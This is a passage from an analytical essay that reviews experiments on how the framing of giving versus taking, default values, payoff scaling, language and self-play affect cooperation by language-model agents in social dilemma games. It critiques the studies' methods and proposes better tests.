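| 5 | 75 | 100 | Full lake, some income | Full house again |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | Full lake, best steady income | Full house again |
| 15 | 25 | 50 | Lake half empty | Half the trash gone |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | Lake destroyed | House clean |

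Both stories use the same equation, but a stock of 100 is the best outcome at the lake and the worst in the house. If each agent answers 20, the stock falls to zero in both, which ruins the fishers but solves the housemates' problem. The stories are not payoff-equivalent, though, because removing a unit earns a fisher money but requires effort from a housemate.

GPT-4o-mini appears to have given this answer at the lake. Its agents caught 20 tons each in every run, which emptied the lake at the first harvest. The same answer in the house would have removed all the trash. GPT-4o-mini's survival time could therefore have risen from 1 month at the lake to 12 in the house without any change in its behavior, much as a fixed answer of 15 tokens can produce a cooperation gap by itself.

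A fixed habit doesn't fully explain every model's behavior. GPT-4o-mini's removals were irregular over the year, so it didn't keep answering 20. Qwen2.5-0.5B failed in both stories, which no single repeated number would cause. But to show that a model cooperated more in the house, the researchers would also need to compare its agents' choices in the first month, before any discussion and with the same stock.

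The house may also have been easier to save. If trash starts at 100 and the house collapses at 100, the program can't check for collapse before the agents act, or every run would end at once. If it checks afterward, removing one unit is enough to survive the month. Agents who each took 10 units would then pass both tests. A lazy group that removed only 5 units in total would also pass in the house, while its counterpart at the lake, a greedy group, would lose everything.

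One transcript raises further doubts about the rules. In the sixth month of a DeepSeek-V3 run, the agents had agreed to remove at least 15 units each. The landlord reported that they had removed 7, 11, 10, 14 and 8, which add up to exactly 50, and the agents apologized in turn for falling short.

All five agents may have tried to remove 15 units each when the house held only 50. The program would then have divided the trash among them at random, as it does with fish when there are too few, and the agents would have been apologizing for trash that didn't exist. If so, the removals emptied the house, and new trash must arrive in some way other than doubling, or the simulation would have ended there. Alternatively, the house held 100 units and the agents happened to remove exactly half. The reported amounts therefore may not be what the agents chose, which matters because Curvo and colleagues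 describe sudden drops in removal as erratic behavior.

The scoring differs too. At the lake, the lowest survival time is 1 month and the highest total gain is 120. In the house, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0 months and a total loss of 130.

### Loss aversion and chore rotas

Curvo and colleagues connect the better results in the house with loss aversion, which they describe as taking greater risks to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. But removing more trash is the safe choice for the group, and the sacrifice it requires is certain, so it isn't a risk.

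Loss aversion doesn't clearly predict more cooperation here either. An agent that fears losing a livable house should clean more, but one that counts its time and effort as losses should clean less. Loss-based explanations of human choices had the same problem, because it was unclear what starting point people measure losses from. The fishers also face a loss, since an empty lake ends their income.

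The researchers could have tested the idea by keeping the trash story and its payoffs and changing only whether the instructions described the task as keeping the house clean or as stopping it from becoming filthy. Comparing fish with trash also changes the desirable outcome, the reward for acting and the setting.

The setting probably did matter. The agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which the agents at the lake never did. In the DeepSeek-V3 transcript, John proposed that everyone remove 12 units and that one volunteer remove an extra 5 each month. Kate offered to go first. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from human writing that housemates share unpleasant chores in this way. This explanation is more specific than loss aversion and fits the conversation better.

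Rotas can't explain the first month, though, because the agents don't talk until after their first choices. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake that month, before any discussion. A story about housemates could still have brought sharing to mind from the start, but the transcripts of later meetings can't confirm it.

Although GPT-4o-mini failed at the lake, it cooperated under some conditions. With the universalization sentence, its agents kept fishing for all 12 months and each caught the full 120 tons. It also reduced its catch when the researchers grouped it with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. In one run, Luke, the GPT-4o-mini agent, caught 20 tons while the others caught 10. He said he had thought this was a good balance between his own catch and the lake's future. After the others proposed a limit of 10 tons, he kept to it in the next harvest.

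By then the limit was too high, because the first harvest had left 40 tons, which doubled to 80, and the lake could sustain a catch of only 8 tons per agent. Five agents who kept taking 10 tons each would empty it in the fourth month. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted an average of 3.7 months. The groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents survived the full year because those agents cut their catches further when the stock was low.

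The Amsterdam researchers also tested a change in wording alone by translating the fishery instructions into Japanese. Survival hardly changed, at 12 months for DeepSeek-V3, 11 for GPT-4o and 1 for GPT-4o-mini, and they concluded that the language made no significant difference. Catches changed more, falling from 119 to 86 tons per agent for DeepSeek-V3 and rising from 71 to 87 for GPT-4o. These differences show how little can be inferred from survival about what the agents did, though they could be noise, since the researchers reported no spread for the Japanese runs.

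### Reasoning models that keep their tokens

Several of the researchers behind GovSim also worked on *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which describes contributing to a common good as the inverse of extracting from one. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent chose a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, a contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to each agent.

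Agents in the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other agents. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents saw anonymous records of earlier rounds but couldn't talk. A decision counted as free riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
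|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The models in the lower five rows reason at length before answering, and all of them contributed less than the four that don't. The researchers also classified the reasons agents gave for their contributions. Arguments about cooperation appeared in 92 percent of cases among the models whose cooperation grew or held steady, but in only 28 percent for o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed.

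The five sets of results don't show that reasoning itself reduces cooperation, because they come from three OpenAI models that differ from the others in much more than reasoning. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as the reasoning setting increased. The highest setting also produced the most free riding, but the researchers ran it only once, as they did o1-preview.

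More capable models tended to do better in the lake simulation, where holding back can benefit even a selfish agent. In the public goods game, an agent that calculates its own payoff correctly has a reason to contribute nothing. Better calculation could therefore lead a model to do better in the lake simulation but contribute less in the public goods game, even if its concern for others hadn't changed.

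GPT-4o-mini contributed 74 percent of its tokens in the public goods game and took its entire share of the stock in the fishery. That would be a cooperation gap of +74 points, compared with about +5 for people. But the public goods game had sanctions and a record of past rounds, while the fishery had a growing stock and a stated goal of high income. The model's answers, roughly 15 contributed and 20 taken, are also much closer to each other than the cooperation rates of 74 and 0 percent.

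### A community project

When the same study reframed its game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B's behavior hardly changed, but free riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent. The researchers saw no significant change in either model's core behavior, a conclusion that is hard to accept in o1-mini's case.

The researchers also changed the rules in six ways, including the multiplier, the cost of punishment and the endowment size. Free riding by o1-mini ranged from 51.4 to 90.5 percent under those changes, so a new description of the game lowered it further than any of the rule changes did.

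The difference could still be chance. The original figure averages five runs, while the reworded game and each of the six rule changes had only one. Although a run contains 105 decisions, the agents react to one another, so one generous opening could affect the whole run. In another single run, o1-mini contributed less when the researchers made contributions more productive, which suggests that single runs are noisy. The evidence doesn't establish whether the story has a reliable effect.

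The story renamed the group with sanctions "Accountable", but o1-mini chose it 28.6 percent of the time, almost the same as before, so any real effect didn't come from drawing more agents into that group. The original instructions had deliberately suggested no goal. The new ones told agents that their success depended on how well their group collaborated, and asked them to think about what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". A model that contributed more after reading this may have been following a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

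In both versions, the agents started with the tokens and decided how many to contribute. Comparing the versions therefore tests the effect of a cover story and some added encouragement, but not the difference between giving and taking.

### Newer models and new institutions

The models in the fishery and trash comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably find the lake's arithmetic easy. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven et al., 2025) varied how explicitly the prompt stated the limits of the resource. Older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when they had to infer them.

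A language model that manages a shared lake well can still take advantage of its partners in games where its choices don't affect the future stock. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually did.

Recent work on simulated commons has concentrated on institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governance in a GovSim commons and cites work from the same year on elected leaders and on reputation. Leaders and reputations change what agents can do or what they know about each other, so studying them does not test the effect of changing only the description. The 2026 experiment with GPT-5.4 compared contributing with extracting, but it also changed the payoffs.

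GovSim would need only a small change to test giving against taking. At the start of each month, the program could divide the stock equally among the five fishers and have each choose how many tons to release into the lake. With a full stock, each fisher would hold 20 tons. Releasing 12 would leave the same fish in the lake, and produce the same regrowth and income, as catching 8 in a version that capped each fisher's catch at 20.

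The amounts chosen in the first month would be a better measure for this test than survival time, because no agent has yet seen or heard from the others. Survival time could miss an effect, since a capable model might last 12 months in both versions while leaving more fish in one of them. Researchers would also have to ask some agents in each version how much they will keep and others how much they will leave. Otherwise a model that always answered 20 would again look greedy in one version and generous in the other.

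## Rewording tests and the stability of a model's cooperation

A model that cooperates under one description and defects under another may have no stable tendency to cooperate, or it may have one but find a reason in the second description to act differently. The size of the change isn't enough to tell which is true. The most thorough rewording experiments on models have changed defaults, opponents' names and payoff sizes rather than giving and taking, so their evidence on this question is indirect.

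### Shifts and rankings

A cooperative disposition is a tendency to cooperate that persists across situations and descriptions. Suppose three invented models have these cooperation rates in a public goods game:

| Model | Giving | Taking, if all shift alike | Taking, if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 60% |

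If all three shift alike, each has a cooperation gap of +20 points. Predicting how much a model will cooperate would require knowing the frame, but a test in either frame would identify A as the most cooperative. If the order reverses between frames, the average gap is zero, and a study that pooled the models would report no framing effect. Someone who chose A for a taking task based on the giving test would then have the least cooperative model.

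Stability means that each model's cooperation rate changes little when the prompt is reworded and that the differences between models remain. A change in ranking is informative only if the models' rates clearly differed before the rewording. With 120 replies from each, two models at 50 and 55 percent could swap places by chance.

A model that always answers 10 out of 20 would pass both tests, so researchers also need to change the multiplier on contributions and check that the model's contributions change. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Three copies of a model each decided whether to contribute 10 points, which the program multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared equally. Cooperation generally rose with the multiplier in both English and Vietnamese, although it fell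 faster over the rounds in Vietnamese. Each curve in the paper averages only six to ten runs.

### How consistent people are

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a ‘cooperative phenotype’ that is domain general and temporally stable*, collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others, and the correlation was just as strong when the decisions were made about four months apart. Cooperation did not predict willingness to punish people who broke norms.

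*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports similar stability across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, participants each faced ten situations involving generosity, trust, free riding and other aspects of cooperation, and tended to behave consistently across them.

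A correlation of this kind still leaves much unexplained. Suppose, for example, that the correlation between two games is 0.4 and cooperation follows a normal distribution in each. If one of two randomly chosen people cooperates more in the first game, the chance that she also cooperates more in the second is about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent if the games were unrelated. Correlations also don't measure changes in the average. If everyone cooperated 20 points less in the second game, the correlation would be the same, so people can have a stable disposition and still respond to a frame.

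Similar correlations across language models would be very imprecise, because most studies test only a few models. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.5 to 0.9.

However, researchers can look inside a model for something its choices in different games have in common. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B while it played a dictator game under instructions to be generous or selfish. They used the difference between the two conditions to build a steering vector, a pattern they could add to the model's activity while it answered new prompts. Adding it raised contributions in a public goods game and offers in a bargaining game. In a trust game, where an investor can send money to a partner who may return some, adding the vector raised the model's average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of its money, and subtracting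 it lowered investment to 2.8 percent. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles used as a check.

These results are evidence that one internal mechanism can influence cooperation in several games. They don't show that, without steering, the mechanism is equally active under every description. Because the vector came from the words "generous" and "selfish" in the instructions, it may also partly represent how the model follows such instructions.

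### One default in four wordings

Montero-Porras and colleagues ran the most detailed rewording test in social dilemmas, using extraction and contribution games that each offered choices from 0 to 30. They tested seven models: Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and four from OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and the full, mini and nano sizes of GPT-5.4). After the rules, most prompts gave a default, such as extracting 18 that round, followed by one of four sentences about it.

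The researchers measured the default's influence as net pull, the probability that the default adds to its own value:

net pull = (probability of choosing d when d is the default) − (probability of choosing d when there is no default)

If a model chooses 18 with probability 0.2 when it sees no default and 0.9 when 18 is pre-filled, the net pull is 0.7. The averages below cover six defaults in the extraction game (0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30) and three in the contribution game (0, 15 and 30):

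| Wording | What the sentence tells the model | Extraction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The value is pre-selected, and the model can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Explicit | The value is pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Permissive | The value is a default, and the model should select whatever it prefers | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Instructive | The system suggests the value, and the model should choose its preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

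The permissive sentence produced the lowest average in both games. In the extraction game, it weakened cooperative and harmful defaults alike.

Individual models changed far more than the averages. An extraction of 26 is a revealing default because it matches neither the group's best outcome nor the selfish solution, so the game itself gives no reason to choose it. This table shows the total probability that models put on a default when they saw it, without subtracting what they would have chosen anyway:

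| Model and default | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 26 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4, 26 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, 26 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

GPT-5.4 usually rejected 26 when the prompt called it pre-selected but usually accepted it when the prompt called it pre-filled. Llama rarely accepted 26 with any wording, but it almost always accepted 18, the selfish solution, unless the sentence said it could select whatever it preferred.

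Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that how strongly a default attracts a model's choices depends more on the wording than on which model is choosing. Their per-model averages don't clearly support this. In the extraction game, differences between models account for about 38 percent of the variation in those averages, and differences between wordings account for 33 percent. In the contribution game, models account for 61 percent and wordings for 11 percent. The remaining 28 or 29 percent comes from models responding differently to the same change in wording. This breakdown is rough because the researchers excluded some unreliable readings, so a few averages cover different sets of defaults.

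That remaining part changes the rankings. In the extraction game, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest net pull of the seven models under the neutral wording (0.63) and the lowest under the instructive one (0.38). Qwen3.5 9B rose from the lowest (0.27) to the third-highest (0.90). The rankings under the explicit and instructive wordings were almost identical, so susceptibility to defaults was not simply random, but a test with only the neutral wording would have predicted both of those rankings poorly.

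Defaults had more pull when they differed from the model's favorite among the tested values. In the extraction game with all 31 options, net pull averaged 0.59 for such defaults and 0.25 for the favorite itself. Defaults also had less pull when the model could choose only 0, 15 or 30. Both patterns may arise partly because a default can't raise a value's probability above 1. If a model already chooses a value 80 percent of the time, a default at that value can have a net pull of at most 0.2. With three options, each starts with a third of the probability on average, which leaves less room for an increase than with 31.

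A low default moved the models further toward cooperation than it moved people, but a high default moved them less far toward selfishness. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of extraction game, people who saw no default took 14.4 tokens in the first round. A default of 11 lowered this by 1.5 tokens, and a default of 23 raised it by 5.4. The seven models took an average of 5.5 fewer tokens with the default of 11 and 3.3 more with the default of 23. The effect on people faded over later rounds, while the models made only one choice.

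### Why the two games don't isolate giving from taking

Some models followed defaults in one game and not in the other. Under the neutral wording, GPT-5.4's net pull was 0.63 for extraction and 0.04 for contribution, while Llama's was 0.35 and 0.97. These results alone do not establish that GPT-5.4 is suggestible when taking and Llama when giving.

But the payoffs differ too. A small error has little effect on payoffs in the extraction game, while one missing token in the contribution game can greatly reduce everyone's payoff.

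The contribution game's rules are also uncertain. In the main text, players lose what they contributed if the group falls short. In the supplement's prompt, each player has 50 units in a private account and loses 90 percent of the balance if the group fails. If the models saw that prompt, even a player who contributed nothing lost 45 units when the group failed.

A model that habitually picks the same number in both games could also appear to treat giving and taking differently. With no default, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma and Qwen each favored 0 among the tested values in both games, and GPT-5.1 favored 30 in both. This is weak evidence of a habit, though, because the researchers compared only the tested values, and some of the favorites were unlikely choices overall. For example, GPT-5.4 favored an extraction of 30, but a default of 30 raised the probability of that choice by 0.95, so the probability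 without a default can't have been above 0.05.

The design does show how a default could distort a proper comparison. Suppose the giving and taking forms both start at 0, as the slider did in the study by Haesevoets and colleagues. A model that follows defaults would contribute nothing in the first and take nothing in the second, which gives a cooperation gap of −100 points. If both forms started at 20 instead, the gap would be +100 points.

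### Nudges in a game without other players

Defaults also affect models when nobody else's welfare is at stake. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted a game in which a player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows how many points each type of prize is worth but must pay to see how many of each a basket holds. A nudge here changes how the baskets appear but leaves the player free to choose any of them.

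The later version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), covers more recent models and concludes that models respond far more strongly than people to most nudges, whether these lead to better or worse outcomes. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports these figures for the 14 models:

| Nudge | People who followed it | Models |
|---|---|---|
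| One basket is the default | 88% | 99 to 100% for several models |
| A random basket suggested early | 35% | Much higher for many models |
| A random basket suggested late | 25% | 7 to 13% for some models |
| An unhelpful prize made cheaper to inspect | 57% | 83 to 100% for most models |

The default result is the least worrying of these because the default was the basket with the most prizes, and following it usually helped. In the earlier study, people earned about 161 points without the default and 175 with it, while GPT-4o mini went from 143 to 180. A model that accepts such a default every time may be using a good rule. The result for prizes that took fewer points to inspect is stronger evidence of a problem, because the researchers chose those prizes at random and inspecting an unimportant prize wastes points.

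Asking models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not reliably fix this. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used much more computation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) suggests that the problem could persist as agents become more capable, because developers train them to follow instructions and match human preferences. On that account, a model may treat a pre-filled value as a hint about what the user wants.

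### Playing against oneself

Some experiments change what a model reads about the other player. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran a 20-round public goods game in which each of two models received 10 points a round and every contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The models read either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. Each model also received an instruction to prioritize collective welfare, an instruction to prioritize its own payoff, or neither.

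The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions. This table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it thought it was playing itself:

| Model | Both told to be collective: original, reworded | Both told to be selfish: original, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3, −0.5 | +3.0, +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4, −0.3 | +3.3, +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1, +0.4 | +2.0, −0.5 |
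| Qwen3 235B | −2.8, −0.1 | +2.6, −0.6 |

In the original version, the same information made models less cooperative when they had collective instructions and more cooperative when they had selfish ones. When both sides had neutral instructions, it changed contributions by at most about half a point.

Long and Teplica describe the changes as surviving the rewording in weaker form. But across the four models and nine combinations of instructions, the effect had the same direction in both versions in only 22 of 36 cases, and chance alone would produce about 18. The second version also stopped reminding models of the rules and their opponent each round and no longer asked for their reasoning, so the new wording may not be responsible for the differences between versions.

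Even a selfish model may have a reason to contribute more if it believes it is playing itself. If its counterpart will make the same choice, contributing one point brings in 1.6 points, 0.8 from its own contribution and 0.8 from its counterpart's. This explanation fits the original results under selfish instructions but not those under collective instructions. In another experiment, where four real copies played each other, the effect under collective instructions was reversed, and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew it was playing copies of itself.

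### Larger numbers and other languages

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change the best selfish response to each move, so standard game theory predicts no effect on choices. This isn't strictly a change of frame, because the payoffs are different. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each lasting ten rounds between two copies of the same model.

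The prompt told a story about a criminal interrogation and asked the players to keep their penalties low. At the basic scale, both players received 2 penalty points if they cooperated and 6 if they defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows cooperation rates at two of them and the full range:

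| Model | Multiplied by 0.01 | Multiplied by 2 | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 37.1–45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 63.7% | 43.8–68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 71.0% | 68.2–87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 42.7% | 39.9–49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 27.4–91.0% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest scale and the most cooperative when the penalties were doubled. Averaging the models hides much of this variation. Their combined cooperation rate varied by 15 points across the ten scales, while a typical model's rate varied by 25. The effect of scale common to all the models explains 5.8 percent of the variation in cooperation, and differences in how the models respond to scale explain 17.9 percent.

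Language follows the same pattern. Its common effect accounts for 1.5 percent, and differences in how the models respond to it account for 17.0 percent. At the basic scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more than Gemini in English (86 percent compared with 74) but less in French (55 percent compared with 78). Each figure is based on 40 games. The Arabic and Chinese prompts can't be compared as directly with the others, because they list penalties but ask the players to maximize a reward.

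Han and colleagues point out that the prediction of no change applies only to a player who cares about nothing but the stated penalties. The criminal story stays the same when the penalties shrink, so it could matter more when they are tiny. Decimals such as 0.06 may also be harder for a model to interpret than 6. Most of the large changes occurred at or below the basic scale, which fits that explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it.

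The prompt also described each player as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Qwen cooperated 80 percent of the time when called selfish and 7 percent when called cooperative. The researchers suspect that the story is ambiguous, because a cooperative suspect could be one who helps her partner or one who helps the police. If so, Qwen may have followed the instruction consistently while the researchers scored its choices the opposite way.

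### Three explanations for a changed choice

A model may cooperate less after a change of frame because it predicts less cooperation from others. It may instead be applying a different norm, such as a rule about sharing chores or respecting common property. Or the new wording may change its choice without changing its prediction or the norm it applies.

Experimenters could distinguish these by asking a model in both frames what it expects from others and how much it would cooperate at each level of cooperation by them, as the strategy method does with people. Suppose a model contributes 12 of 20 tokens when giving and leaves 6 when taking. Each explanation predicts a different set of answers, as in this invented example:

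| What the frame changes | Expected from others (giving, taking) | Tokens given or left per token expected (giving, taking) | Predicted choice (giving, taking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | 15, 7.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 12, 6 |
| The norm | 15, 15 | 0.8, 0.4 | 12, 6 |
| Only the response to wording | 15, 15 | 0.8, 0.8 | 12, 12 |

If expectations about others are responsible, the model's schedule of conditional contributions is the same in both frames, and holding others' behavior fixed should close the gap between frames. If the norm is responsible, the schedule changes with the frame, and the model's judgments of how appropriate each choice is should change too. If the choice only follows the wording, neither expectations nor schedules predict it. Small rewordings within one frame, such as replacing "withdraw" with "move to your account", should then matter about as much as the change from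 giving to taking.

More than one explanation may be correct. People's expectations and conditional contributions both differed between the giving and taking frames, and confusion added to the difference.

With models, unlike people, an experimenter can ask each question in a new conversation, so a model's stated expectation can't be an attempt to justify a choice it has just made. But the stated expectation is also a response to the prompt. If the word "withdraw" makes a model produce lower numbers in general, it could lower both the expectation and the contribution, and the result would look like a change in expectations.

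A safer test would set expectations directly, for instance by stating that the other three players have already contributed or left an average of 10 tokens.

The existing results suggest different explanations. Telling a model that it is playing against itself gives it information about the other player, so its expectations about that player are a plausible cause, though nobody measured them. The chore rotas in the trash scenario suggest a norm that the models associate with shared houses. The word "competing", which sharply reduced GPT-4's cooperation in Engel and colleagues' experiment, could have changed its expectations, its norms or its understanding of the goal.

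The default experiment is the best evidence that wording alone can change a model's choices. Neither "pre-selected" nor "pre-filled" gives a model new information about the other players or about what is fair. A model's choice might still depend partly on assuming that the other players saw the same default and would follow it, but that assumption would be equally reasonable under both wordings.

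### When a response to context is reasonable

Sensitivity to context is often a sign of understanding. The divider in Dufwenberg and colleagues' thought experiment gives different amounts when the game's name changes what she thinks the other person expects. A guest who takes food from a buffet but not from a stranger's plate is being consistent. Similarly, a default may be a recommendation from someone who knows more, and a model that ignored every such hint would be a poor assistant.

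On this view, it could also be reasonable for a model to cooperate more in one frame than the other. The payoffs are the same, but people may infer from the starting position who has a claim to the tokens, and they judge contributions differently from restraint. A model that expects human partners to react differently in the two frames might be right to choose differently.

This defense covers only wording that gives a reader some reason to act differently. It doesn't justify GPT-5.4 putting a probability of 0.27 on a pointless extraction when the prompt calls it pre-selected and 0.88 when the prompt calls it pre-filled. It also doesn't justify a response that is out of proportion to the reason. If a model's cooperation depends on such details, whoever writes the form can largely decide whether the model cooperates, perhaps without realizing it.

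The difficulty is that giving and taking lie between these cases, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the starting position should matter. Experimenters don't need to settle that in order to check whether a model is responding to it. They can write several versions of each frame that mean the same thing and compare the gap between the frames with the variation within them. If cooperation differs across such versions with a standard deviation of s points, and the experimenters use k versions of each frame, the standard error of the cooperation gap is at least

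s × √(2/k)

If s is 15 points and each frame has one version, the standard error of the gap between frames is 21 points, however many replies the experimenters collect from each prompt. A gap of 20 points would be unremarkable. The experimenters would need 72 versions of each frame to measure a gap of 5 points, about the size usually found in people, with a standard error of 2.5.
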